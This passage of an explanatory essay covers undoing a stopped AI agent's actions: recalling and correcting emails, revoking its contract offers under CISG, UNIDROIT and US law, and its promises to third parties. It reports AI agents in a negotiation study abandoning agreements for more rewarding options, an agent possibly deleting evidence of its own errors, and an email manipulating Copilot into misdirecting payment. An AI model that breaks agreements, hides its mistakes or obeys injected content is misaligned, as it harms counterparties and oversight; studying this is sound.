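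Deleting a message can still reduce harm when each further reading would do damage, for example if the agent had attached the guests' home addresses to an invitation. The association should still assume that somebody has seen the addresses. Zulip's *Edit or delete a message*, a help page for a chat program, recommends that anyone who posts a password by accident change it, even if they delete the message, because email or phone notifications may already have included it. Guests can't change their home addresses like that, so the association would have to tell them about the disclosure.

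### Deletion, correction or silence

A correction is usually best when people may act on a false statement. It reaches those who have read the original, and it works on ordinary email, where deletion is impossible. Vanlightly describes a similar practice in databases that never overwrite entries. To retract an error, the system publishes a corrected entry and leaves the old one in place, so anyone can see what changed.

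Each correction also takes up the recipient's time, and a person who gets three in a day may stop reading them. A correction can spread the mistake if it repeats too much of it. An email about leaked addresses, for instance, should identify the attachment to delete without quoting from it.

It is reasonable not to send a correction when the error won't affect what anyone does. If the invitation misspells the name of a session, a correction would waste more time than the mistake. But the association should judge this from the recipient's point of view, because a change of room within the museum may look trivial to the organisers but matter a great deal to an invitee who uses a wheelchair.

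A sender can both delete a message and correct it, as long as the correction makes sense to someone who still has the original. If Outlook recalls an email and sends a replacement, the recall may fail for some people, who will then have two conflicting emails. The replacement should therefore state which details it corrects. Similarly, if the speaker post went out at 17:00 with a wrong name, deleting it would prevent some people from seeing the mistake, but those who had already read it would need a corrected post.

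### When a recall attracts attention or hides evidence

Noticing a recall can make the recipient more interested in the original message. When WhatsApp introduced deletion for everyone, Price (2017), in *Now WhatsApp Allows You to Delete Messages*, pointed out that the notice left behind would show recipients that the sender had something to hide. A blogger at CodeTwo, an email software company, becomes curious about an email as soon as a recall notice arrives. If the email is still in the inbox, the notice may lead the recipient to read something they would otherwise have skipped.

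Anyone in an iMessage conversation can tap "Edited" on a message and read its earlier versions. This makes editing an especially poor way to hide something, but it is useful for correcting a wrong venue, because the invitee can see exactly what changed.

Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) reports that some people were confused when a message they had read vanished without notice. Microsoft therefore added optional notices, off by default, which an administrator can turn on for all recalled messages or only for those the recipient had read. The second setting seems better for most organisations because it explains the disappearance without alerting people who never saw the message.

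The recipient may also need the message as evidence. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*, written before recall worked between organisations, gives the example of an email that manipulates the results of Microsoft's Copilot assistant so that the user sends money to the wrong account. An attacker who could recall the email could remove the traces. The list of trusted organisations makes this harder, but an attacker who took over an account at one of them might still be able to recall the email.

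The same concern applies to an agent's mistakes. If the conference agent had promised an invitee free travel, recalling the email would remove the invitee's proof without settling whether the association owes the fare. If the €6,200 offer were deleted from the caterer's mailbox, the caterer could not tell from the deletion that the association had withdrawn it.

Microsoft acknowledges that Exchange doesn't record recalls in its mailbox audit logs. The association should keep its own copy of every recalled message and record who recalled it and why. It would also be sensible to let only a named member of staff recall messages, because an agent that could do so might delete the evidence of its own errors, perhaps while sincerely trying to tidy up.

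### Rollback and effects the agent does not own

Research on agents has given little attention to undoing their actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the handling of an agent's stored information, and finds that researchers have studied how agents store and retrieve information more than how they correct it or give it up. The survey says its collection of works maps a defined field but is not exhaustive. The collection includes benchmarks and studies of failures, which often have nothing to roll back, so rollback may be more common in working systems than in the literature.

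A rollback mechanism wouldn't let an agent take back an email. The association can restore the agent's memory to its state at 13:00, but the invitations the agent sent at 13:30 remain in other people's mailboxes. Restoring the memory could make matters worse if the agent then forgot sending them.

*Always-On Agents* separates an agent's memory from its external commitments and its effects on other systems. The survey still counts these commitments and effects as part of what the agent must account for, and argues that they must remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them. Its examples of matters that outlast a single session include a half-completed purchase.

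Linking each outbox entry to its source helps staff find who needs a correction, though it can't retrieve an email. Suppose the agent took the venue from an old spreadsheet and used it in the invitations and an email to the projector supplier. Correcting the spreadsheet would fix only later messages. With the links, a member of staff can search for every message based on the old venue and find the supplier as well as the invitees. The agent's developers should therefore keep the links when they restore or clear its memory.

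### Correcting the 15 invitations

The association can't recall most of the twelve delivered invitations. If two went to its own staff on Exchange Online, it could remove those, but both people would still need the correct venue in case they had read the email. Sending everyone a correction is simpler.

For the three in-flight invitations, the correction has to work whether the original arrived, failed or is still on its way. A correction that reads only "the venue is now the museum" would confuse someone who never received an invitation. The association can avoid the problem by sending all 15 people a complete new invitation:

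> **Subject:** Conference invitation: new venue, City Museum
>
> We would like to invite you to our conference on [date] at the City Museum, [address]. Please reply by [date].
>
> You may have received an invitation that gives the town hall as the venue, or one may reach you in the next few days. Please use the details in this email instead. If you have already accepted, you don't need to reply again.
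>
> If you have booked travel or a hotel because of the earlier invitation, please call [name] on [number]. If you forwarded it to anyone, please forward this email too.

The association can send the new email without finding out what happened to the three originals. Anyone who receives both emails can tell which one to follow, even if the old one arrives second. The new email should come from the same address as the original, because a change of venue from an unfamiliar sender could look like fraud.

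Each correction in the outbox needs a new key, such as "correction-13", and a link to the invitation it replaces. The old entries should stay in the record, marked as replaced, so staff can explain the discrepancy if an invitee phones about the town hall. The 25 invitations still in the outbox also name the town hall, so the association should discard them and queue new ones.

If one of the three originals bounces because the address is wrong, the correction to that address will probably bounce too. Someone will then have to find another address or phone the invitee.

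## Ending an unfinished negotiation

If the caterer emails on Thursday to accept the agent's €6,200 offer, nobody may read the message, and the association may have to pay for a lunch it no longer needs. Whoever clears up after the agent has to find the negotiations in which the other side can still accept an offer, and end the ones the association doesn't want.

### What counts as an offer

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are model rules from an intergovernmental institute. Businesses can adopt them for a contract, and arbitrators and courts sometimes use them to fill gaps in other law. UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* reproduces them with the official comments. Under the Principles, a proposal is an offer if it is definite enough for a plain "yes" to complete the deal and shows that the sender intends to be bound by that "yes". Calling the proposal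 an "offer" is evidence of that intention but doesn't prove it.

| Stage | What the agent might have written or received | Effect if the association does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | "What would lunch for 80 people cost?" | None, since there is nothing to accept |
| Invitation to deal | A public request for quotes | Caterers can make offers, which the association can ignore |
| Offer | "We offer €6,200 for the attached menu" | The caterer can create a contract by accepting |
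| Acceptance | "We accept your offer" | There is already a contract |
| Agreement in principle | "Menu and price agreed, contract to follow" | It depends on whether both sides meant to be bound before signing |

A public request for quotes can be an offer if it gives detailed specifications and promises the contract to the lowest bidder who meets them. A message can also be an offer when details are missing. In one official example, a company asks its usual technician to service the computers in a second office, and their earlier contracts supply the missing terms. If the association had used the same caterer for years, "same as last year, for 80?" might be an offer.

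An agreement in principle is the hardest stage to classify. A signed memorandum that covers all the important terms may already be a contract, even if the parties plan a formal signing later. If it contains a clause such as "not binding until final agreement is executed", there is no contract until then. Two companies that start work with minor points unsettled may also have made a contract, even if neither wrote "I accept", so a deposit the agent has paid could matter more than its last email in deciding whether a contract exists.

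Someone also has to read the incoming mail, because a stopped agent won't object to new terms, and silence can make them binding. If the caterer replied that it would do the lunch for €6,500, that would generally be a new offer, and the association could let it lapse. But if the two sides had already agreed by phone and the caterer then sent a written confirmation with a small extra term, that term would become part of the contract under the Principles unless the association objected without undue delay.

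### Taking back an offer

The Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (United Nations, 1980) provides two ways to take back an offer. The sender can withdraw an offer, even an irrevocable one, if the withdrawal reaches the other party before the offer does or at the same time. Once the offer arrives, it takes effect, and the sender can only revoke it. Article 16 allows this if the revocation arrives before the other party has sent an acceptance.

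An offer sent by email can rarely be withdrawn. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an email reaches someone once they can retrieve it at an address they have designated, whether or not they read it. Until then, the sender can still withdraw the offer. If the caterer's mail server were down on Tuesday, the offer might not arrive until Thursday, and the association could withdraw it by phone before then. An offer still in the outbox has no legal effect, so the association can discard it.

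The 1880 English case *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* shows why the arrival time matters. On 1 October, a Cardiff firm posted an offer of 1,000 boxes of tinplate to a New York firm. Prices then rose by 25%, and on 8 October the Cardiff firm posted a revocation. The New York firm received the offer on 11 October and accepted by telegram that day. The revocation arrived on 20 October. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, the court held that the contract dated from 11 October, because an acceptance took effect when the buyer sent it but a revocation took effect only on arrival. The judge pointed out that otherwise nobody who accepted a posted offer could be sure of having a contract until enough time had passed to rule out a revocation posted before the acceptance.

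The association therefore needs evidence that the revocation reached the caterer at an address the caterer normally uses for such notices. An agent's log entry that it "revoked the offer at 13:58" is not enough. In one of the Principles' official examples, a notice sent to an unusual email address fails because the recipient had no reason to look there.

### Promises to keep an offer open

The agent told the caterer that its offer was open until noon on Friday. In *Byrne*, the judge thought it didn't matter whether an offer gives a time for acceptance. At common law, a promise to keep an offer open generally doesn't bind the person who makes it unless the other side gave something in return. Most civil-law systems, such as Germany's, treat offers as binding for a time by default.

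As a compromise, the CISG makes offers revocable unless they indicate that they are irrevocable, "whether by stating a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise". The UNIDROIT Principles use the same words, but according to the official comment, a fixed time does not always make an offer irrevocable. "Open until noon on Friday" might be a promise to keep the offer open until then, or it might only set the time when the offer lapses. The agent probably didn't choose between these meanings, so a court would have to decide which one applies.

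US law has a special rule for offers to buy or sell goods. New York's version, *Section 2-205 Firm Offers* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a merchant from revoking such an offer if a signed record gives assurance that it will stay open. The merchant is bound for the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated, but never for more than three months. The "signed record" wording took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205* (2025).

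Both the CISG and the US rule cover sales of goods. Sandwiches delivered in boxes are goods, but a lunch with cooks and waiters is probably mainly a service, which would fall under neither. The CISG applies mainly to sales between businesses in different countries. The United States has joined it, so a sale between a New York firm and a German one normally falls under the CISG rather than New York's rule.

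### When the other side has relied on the offer

An offer can also become irrevocable because of what the other side does. The leading US case began on 28 July 1955, when a building contractor named Drennan was preparing a bid for a school in California. Subcontractors phoned in between 50 and 75 prices that day. Star Paving offered the lowest paving price, $7,131.60, and Drennan used it in his winning bid of $317,385. The next morning, before he could accept, Star Paving told him that its price was a mistake. It refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After months of searching, Drennan hired another firm for $10,948.60.

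Justice Traynor (1958), in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, held that Star Paving had to pay the difference of $3,817. Star Paving had reason to expect Drennan to use its price and wanted him to, since it could get the job only if he won. Drennan was now bound by his own bid. Traynor therefore found that the offer implied a promise not to revoke it. The Supreme Court of California later described this as a promise to keep the bid open for a reasonable time after the award, so that the contractor had a chance to accept it.

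The decision has limits that matter for agents. Traynor would have let a bidder withdraw a bid that stated it was revocable. Drennan could not have relied on a price he had reason to believe was a mistake, but paving bids in that area commonly varied by 160%, so a low bid did not give him reason to suspect one. A contractor also loses the protection by waiting to accept a bid while looking for a better price.

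Section 87(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, states a more general rule. If the person making an offer should expect the other side to take substantial action because of it before accepting, and the other side does, the offer is binding to the extent necessary to avoid injustice. Under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), an offer can't be revoked if the other side reasonably treated it as irrevocable and acted in reliance on it.

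### The caterer's offer on three timelines

Suppose the association decides on Tuesday afternoon to cancel the lunch. In the table, the lunch counts as a sale of goods so that both sets of rules can apply. If the lunch is mainly a service, the common-law rules would apply in the US, without the special rule for merchants.

| Timeline | Under the CISG | Under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| The association phones at 15:00 on Tuesday, before the caterer has replied | The offer ends, unless "open until noon on Friday" made it irrevocable; if it did, the caterer can still accept | The offer ends, unless the association is a merchant and its signed message promised to keep the offer open |
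| The caterer emails an acceptance at 9:00 on Wednesday, and the association phones at 9:05 | The revocation is too late, and there is a contract once the acceptance arrives | There is a contract, at the latest when the acceptance arrives |
| The caterer buys food on Wednesday morning without replying, and the association phones at noon | The caterer can still accept if it reasonably treated the offer as irrevocable | The caterer may be able to enforce the offer or recover its loss |

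On the second timeline, the acceptance binds the association even if nobody has read it in the agent's mailbox. The association should therefore check that mailbox, including the junk folder, before phoning the caterer. Otherwise, staff may tell the caterer that the association is revoking an offer when it is breaking a contract.

The two systems would also treat a lost acceptance differently. Under the CISG, the association can't revoke its offer once the caterer has sent its acceptance, but no contract forms until the acceptance arrives. Under the traditional postal rule, a contract forms as soon as the caterer posts its letter, even if it never arrives. It is less clear whether that rule applies to email. English courts refused to extend it to telex, an early form of text messaging between offices.

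On the third timeline, the caterer has a weaker case than Drennan did. Drennan couldn't accept until he had won the school contract, but the caterer could have accepted in a one-line email before buying the food. A court might still sympathise with the caterer if the agent had urged them to order early. In some circumstances, buying the food could itself count as an acceptance.

The amount at stake depends on the remedy. Suppose the lunch would cost the caterer €4,500 to provide, and the caterer has already spent €900 of that on food it can't use elsewhere. If there is a contract, the caterer can claim the amount that would leave it as well off as if it had provided the lunch. That is the €6,200 price minus the €3,600 it no longer has to spend, or €2,600. If a court compensates only what the caterer spent in reliance on the deal, the amount is €900. The association might have paid nothing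 if it had told the caterer on Tuesday.

### Breaking off talks

A party can usually end a negotiation without liability if no one has made an offer yet. Article 2.1.15 of the UNIDROIT Principles allows a party to negotiate without reaching an agreement, but makes it liable for losses it causes by negotiating or breaking off in bad faith. Those losses include the other side's expenses and any missed chance to make a deal with someone else. They generally don't include the profit the other side would have made from the failed deal.

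In one official example, a company assures an applicant that they will get a franchise if they gain experience and invest $300,000. The applicant spends two years preparing, and the company then demands a much larger investment. The applicant can recover the cost of preparing. In another example, a bank's branch office negotiates a loan at length, then reveals at the last minute that it had no authority to sign and that head office has refused. The customer can recover expenses and the profit lost because of the delay in borrowing elsewhere.

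The bank example resembles the case of an agent that keeps negotiating after losing its authority. A crash at 14:00 is not bad faith, but the association would be acting in bad faith if it decided on Tuesday to cancel the conference and left the agent haggling with hotels until Friday. The Principles give continuing negotiations with no intention of reaching an agreement as an example of bad faith. The association could avoid the problem by promptly stopping the agent and telling the hotels.

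English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith, and in *Walford v Miles* (1992) the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to do so. German law imposes duties of care on parties once they start negotiating. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, breaching an express agreement to negotiate in good faith makes all the usual contract remedies available. In *Agreements to negotiate in good faith*, a draft of the official comment, Cohen (2016) adds that a promise in a long-term contract to use "best efforts" to resolve an issue may amount to the same duty. A language model might easily write "best efforts" as a polite phrase.

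### Who an automated offer binds

The association can't avoid the catering contract just because software made the offer. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The section covers dealings between two programs and between a program and a person.

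The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), published a Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The commission adopted the text in 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who used the system to take that action. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. The action can still be attributed to that person if the outcome was unexpected.

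The offer does not lapse when the agent stops, because the association made it and still exists. A crash therefore differs from the earlier case Traynor mentions in *Drennan*, in which an unpaid option to buy ended when the person who gave it died. The agent may also keep its power to bind the association for a time after losing its authority, if the caterer doesn't know about the loss.

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The caterer should have suspected a mistake if the agent had offered €62,000 for an ordinary lunch for 80 people, but would have had no way of knowing that an offer of €6,200 was over the agent's €5,600 budget. Parties can agree on a different rule, and other law on mistakes still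 applies.

Businesses can write similar rules into their contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute is preparing model terms with UNCITRAL but has not yet adopted them. The working draft from May, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), lets the parties define an "unexpected outcome" by the limits in their contract, by what was reasonable to expect, or by the settings the user chose. In one version, the user is not bound by such an outcome. In another, the user must object promptly, and both sides then review what happened. In a third, a user who doesn't give prompt notice stays bound.

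The notice requirement is fair to the other party, who needs to know whether to start work. But it is risky for someone whose agent has stopped, because the agent may have been the only one monitoring the negotiation. A business that agrees to such a term should have its software alert a person whenever the agent stops while an offer is open.

### Agents that don't do what they agreed

An agent might not do what it agreed to in a negotiation. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this with a game for two language-model agents. The agents shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each needed some for its own projects. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of a resource than there was, neither scored any points.

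The experiment consisted of 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Talking helped a great deal. When the agents' goals conflicted most, they achieved 63.2% of the best possible joint score with messages and 18.0% without. But a language model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds. Agents asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, and the judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of those.

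Yao and colleagues describe cases where an agent proposed a split, then ignored its own proposal and worked out its purchase from scratch. In other cases, the partner accepted the agent's plan, but the agent then noticed a more rewarding option and took it. Giving both agents full details of each other's projects lowered the rate of abandoned agreements only from 14.8% to 13.8% for the pair of models tested, which suggests that a lack of information about the partner was not the problem.

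These percentages are rough. The researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on only 40 rounds, and agreement was moderate for most categories. The models were not the strongest available, and newer ones may keep their agreements more often. The game also had no contract or reputation at stake.

In part of the experiment, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, as a restarted agent might. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, while Sonnet did slightly better. But forgetting helped Qwen when the two agents' goals were fully compatible, apparently because it stopped them from repeating a poor early split.

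After the agent stops, the association should compare each agreement in its messages with the order, booking or payment that followed. If the agent agreed on lunch for 80 but ordered for 60, the caterer can still hold the association to what they agreed. The caterer may also have used an agent that wrote "confirmed" without reserving a kitchen, so it is worth asking a person there what has been booked.

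### Wording offers so that they end safely

The agent can avoid most of these difficulties by wording its proposals carefully from the start. An expiry time limits how long an unattended offer can cause trouble, but it needs more detail than "noon on Friday". Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a deadline normally follows the time zone of the party who set it. If the last day is a holiday where the other party works, the deadline normally moves to the next working day. In one official example, an offer that is firm until 1 March, a holiday for the recipient, can still be accepted on 2 March. If Friday were a holiday for the caterer, the agent's offer could still be open on Monday.

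The agent should also state whether it can revoke the offer before the deadline. The agent's actual wording leaves much more room for argument than "This offer lapses at 12:00 Berlin time on Friday, even if that is a holiday, and we may revoke it at any time before you accept."

For a larger purchase, the agent can avoid making a binding offer at all:

> We are considering €6,200 for the attached menu. This is not an offer. There will be no contract until [name], our events manager, confirms the order in writing.

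Under the Principles, a party has to insist on such a condition, so a passing mention of "final approval" might not be enough. The condition should also require a person to confirm the deal. If the agent can confirm its own deals, it might do so after a restart without checking whether the conference is still happening.

The drawback of this protection is that a caterer with no firm offer has little reason to keep the date free and may take another booking. When the association needs to secure a supplier, a binding offer that expires soon may be better. The agent could make an offer that lasts 24 hours and renew it each day while the agent is running. If the agent stopped, the offer would last at most another 24 hours, instead of up to 70. Some caterers would find the daily emails annoying.

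Payment permissions can expire too. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, a user signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy and can include an expiry time. After that time, a payment system that checks the mandate should refuse to pay. But an expired mandate does not revoke an offer. If the mandate expires on Wednesday and the caterer accepts on Thursday, the association may have a contract but no working way to pay. Each offer should therefore expire before its mandate, with enough time left to pay.

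### Paying to leave a contract

Once the caterer has accepted, the association can't revoke its offer, but the contract can allow for a change of plan. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose contracts for software agents that trade with each other, in which either side can leave by paying the other an agreed penalty. A contract with a different clause for every possible event quickly becomes too long, and one side may lie about an event that only it can see. With a fixed penalty, neither side has to prove why it is leaving.

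Leaving a deal can benefit both sides. Suppose the caterer has accepted the €6,200 lunch and can leave the deal by paying a €1,000 penalty. A wedding party then offers it €8,500 for the same day, and the work would cost the caterer the same. The caterer earns €2,300 more by switching, so it is €1,300 better off after paying the penalty. The association hires another caterer for €6,900, which is €700 more than before, but the €1,000 penalty leaves it €300 ahead.

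Economists call this efficient breach. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) argues that agents need to know the cost of leaving in advance to work out whether to keep a contract. But a penalty that is too low can encourage harmful exits. If the penalty were €200 and the wedding paid €6,700, the caterer would gain €300 by leaving, while the association would lose €500.

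There is also an incentive to wait. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a customer agrees to pay a supplier 52.5. The customer can leave the contract by paying 30, and the supplier by paying 20. Each then learns its own best alternative but not the other's. The customer's alternative price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier's alternative payment anywhere from 0 to 110. The supplier has to decide first whether to leave.

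If the supplier knew that the customer would stay, it would leave for any job paying more than 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But the customer will leave if it finds a price below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. The supplier would then be free to take its other job and would also receive 30. With another job paying b, the supplier compares:

- leaving: b − 20
- staying: 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

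The supplier does better by leaving only if its offer elsewhere, b, is more than about 87.0. A supplier with an offer of 80 therefore stays, although it would gain 7.5 by leaving if the customer were certain to stay.

Even with this waiting, the contract helps both of them. The customer's expected cost is about 45.8, compared with 50 if it had taken its best alternative without a contract. The supplier's expected income is about 61.7, compared with 55. A contract with no exit couldn't have helped both, since the supplier would have wanted at least 55 and the customer would have paid at most 50. The calculation assumes that each side knows how likely the other's alternatives are, which the association and the caterer would have to guess.

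An association that has decided to cancel might also wait, hoping that the caterer will cancel first and pay the penalty, while the caterer may be turning down other work. Sandholm and Lesser note that a penalty can rise over time, which would give the association a reason to cancel early. A rising penalty is dangerous if an agent has stopped and nobody is watching the dates, so the commitment record should include the date of each increase and the name of someone who can give notice.

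Some legal systems refuse to enforce penalty clauses, and *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out that an agent's owner might use legal doctrines to avoid paying a penalty that has no basis in law. It would therefore be safer to set the penalty near the other side's likely loss.

Sandholm and Lesser also suggest that an agent could use these contracts to make the same offer to several suppliers at once, then leave all but one of the contracts that result. This saves time if the agent keeps running. If it stopped after making offers to three caterers, all three could accept, and the association would have three lunches for the same day. Leaving two of the contracts, each with a €500 exit penalty, would cost €1,000. The record should link such offers to each other, so that when one caterer accepts, software outside the agent can immediately revoke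 the offers to the other two.

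## Promises the agent made to third parties

The caterer can still turn down the agent's offer, but the hotel already has a promise that it will receive the room numbers by 16:00. The agent can't keep that promise once it has stopped. The association still can, and it has four options:

1. Keep the promise another way, for example by having a member of staff phone the hotel.
2. Transfer the promise to someone who agrees to take it on.
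3. Ask the hotel to release the association from it.
4. Warn the hotel that the confirmation won't come, and pay for any loss.

The association should first try to get the hotel what the agent promised, through a phone call or a willing replacement. If that fails, it should ask to be released from the promise, which lets the hotel decide. A warning should come last, because it only tells the hotel what the association has already decided. Going straight to the warning would often be convenient, but whether that is acceptable depends on what a promise requires.

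### Loss prevention and fidelity

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep promises through more general duties about the expectations people create in each other. Under his principle of loss prevention, someone who has led another person to expect something, and has good reason to think that person will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can be enough. Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explain that compensation can be enough too.

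If the agent had written only that it expected to have the room numbers by 16:00, the association could have cancelled the conference and still met this duty by phoning the hotel while there was time to sell the rooms.

Scanlon's principle of fidelity is stricter. For the hotel promise, its conditions would be:

1. The association freely and deliberately led the hotel to expect the confirmation, unless the hotel agreed to go without it.
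2. The association knew that the hotel wanted to be sure of this.
3. The association was trying to give the hotel that assurance and had good reason to think it had succeeded.
4. The hotel knew all this.
5. The association meant the hotel to know, and knew that it did.
6. The hotel knew that too.

If all six are true, a warning is no longer enough, and the association must send the confirmation unless the hotel consents to go without it or there is a special justification.

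The duty doesn't depend on anyone losing money. In one of Scanlon's examples, a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but breaking it would still wrong him. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen, 2011) describes a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother while the two travel abroad. She wants peace of mind, but mainly she wants the boy to be safe, and a phone call to say that his brother had stopped looking after him wouldn't keep him safe.

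Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject the principle, because a speaker can easily avoid being bound just by adding that the plan may change. An agent that isn't sure it can do something should add the same caveat.

A crash is unlikely to count as a special justification for breaking a promise. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) lists the kinds Scanlon accepts, which include emergencies and threats. A crash is hardly an emergency if someone in the office can phone the hotel.

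### Authority over the promised act

In *A Simple Theory of Promising*, Owens (2006) agrees that a warning doesn't discharge a promise but gives a different reason. He argues that people often want the right to decide what someone else will do, as well as information about what will happen. If you promise me a lift home, I can require you to drive me, even if the walk would do me good. You wouldn't have given me that right if you could choose to warn me or pay for a taxi instead.

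This means the association can't drop the confirmation just because it thinks the hotel would earn more by selling the rooms to someone else. The association may be right, but the decision belongs to the hotel.

Owens supports his theory by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor expects me to be ill in bed. You may be surer of my absence than if I had said I intended to stay away. But if I am well, I can go to the party, though I might have to warn you. I couldn't go if I had promised to stay away. This difference would be hard to explain if promises existed only to supply reliable information.

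Lewinsohn raises a similar objection to Scanlon. A student reassures his father that he won't join the army by explaining that he opposes the war and has plans for college. He later changes his mind and enlists. All six of Scanlon's conditions seem to hold, but the student never promised, and he doesn't seem to owe it to his father to stay out of the army. If Lewinsohn is right, an email from the agent explaining why the conference was sure to need the rooms would not oblige the association to take them. The commitment record should therefore keep the agent's exact words.

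Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace also object that Scanlon's principle is circular. The hotel expects the confirmation because the association has a duty to send it, but the duty exists only once the hotel expects the confirmation. Scanlon replies that misleading people about one's plans is wrong anyway, so a promise is evidence of a settled intention and gives the hotel a reason to expect the confirmation. Van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* also defends Scanlon, arguing that the expectation and the duty can begin together. Scanlon's reply is less convincing for an agent, because a language model can write "we will confirm by 16:00" with no plan to do so. The hotel's confidence probably rests on the association's name.

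Theories based on expectations also have trouble with people nobody believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If the duty depends on the expectation, he seems to have no duty to keep it. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, and proposes a revised version. The problem could easily arise with agents, since a hotel clerk who has dealt with agents that didn't follow up may not expect a promised confirmation. It would be odd if the association owed the hotel less because its agent had a bad reputation, and on Owens's theory it would owe the same.

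### Whose promise it is

Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident, because a promiser has to intend to take on an obligation and communicate that intention. In his example, a man goes through a wedding ceremony with an old girlfriend, believing that it is a rehearsal and that she is standing in for his fiancée. He is not obliged to give up marrying his fiancée the next day. Promises by software are puzzling on this view, because perhaps nobody at the association knew about the hotel promise when the agent made it, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend to take on an obligation.

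If the agent had permission to confirm rooms, the association's own intention seems to be enough to make the promise the association's. It chose to let the agent make this kind of commitment, much as an employer does when it sends a clerk to place orders. The promise therefore still holds after the agent stops, as the catering offer does.

Promises the agent had no authority to make are harder to assess. Suppose the association let the agent discuss only this year's rooms, but the agent also promised the hotel next year's conference. On Owens's theory, the association has not made that promise. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah would disagree if the hotel could reasonably take the agent's email as showing an intention to be bound.

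Even if Owens is right, the association isn't free to ignore the email. In his view, people can have duties regarding expectations they create unintentionally, as when a gullible stranger overhears someone's wild claim. The association gave the agent an email account and let it write to hotels, so it should correct the mistake as soon as it finds out. If the hotel has already turned away a booking for next year, it has a good case for compensation. But if the agent stated in every email that it could confirm only this year's rooms, the hotel should have asked before relying on the promise.

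The law may go further and bind the association through apparent authority. Courts can also protect people who have relied on an assurance. In *Goodman et al. v. Dicker* (1948), the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, considered a party that had assured others they would get a franchise. The court barred it from raising defences inconsistent with that assurance because the others had relied on it to their detriment. Legal and moral obligations can still differ, as Shiffrin argues about US contract law in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*. Legal advice that the hotel has no claim therefore doesn't settle whether the association morally owes it anything.

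### Transferring a promise

The association can give the work to someone else without the hotel's permission if it doesn't matter who does it. The hotel needs the room numbers and presumably doesn't care who reads them out. It would matter more if the agent had promised that a particular speaker would open the hotel's new conference hall.

The person taking over a promise has to agree to it. If Owens is right that promises bind only those who mean to take them on, writing a colleague's name in the commitment record doesn't make the promise hers. She may be on holiday or not know that the record exists. Until she accepts, the entry should show that the association has asked her and give a time by which someone else will step in if she hasn't accepted.

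Even then, the association remains responsible to the hotel. Another party, such as a partner organisation taking over the conference, can replace the association only if the hotel agrees. Without this rule, anyone who made a promise could escape it by passing it to someone who couldn't keep it.

### Who can release a promise

Wei and colleagues use the word "standing" for the power to release a promise. The following people have it:

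- the creditor
- anyone the creditor has named to decide about that promise
- anyone the operator's policy allows to release it

Rank alone doesn't entitle anyone to release the agent from a promise. A manager can't release it from a promise made to a member of their team unless the policy allows it, but a junior colleague can if the person who received the promise has put them in charge of the matter.

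Wei and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule in a simulated team chat, where an assistant promises a colleague to do something once a condition is met. The researchers wrote the promise themselves to keep it the same across situations. In most episodes, someone then tried to cancel the request. This could be the creditor, a colleague the creditor had named, another colleague, the manager or a bot, and the message could be a direct statement, a hint or a second-hand report. In other episodes, a colleague claimed the action was impossible, or told the assistant to go ahead after the creditor had cancelled. Later, an automatic notice announced that the condition had been met, and the researchers checked what the assistant did.

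Combining 15 situations, two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings gave 1,440 episodes. Two kinds of promise were used for tuning, and the reported results cover the other six, or 1,080 episodes. One policy had no rule about cancelling. Under the other, only the requester or someone they had named could cancel, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester.

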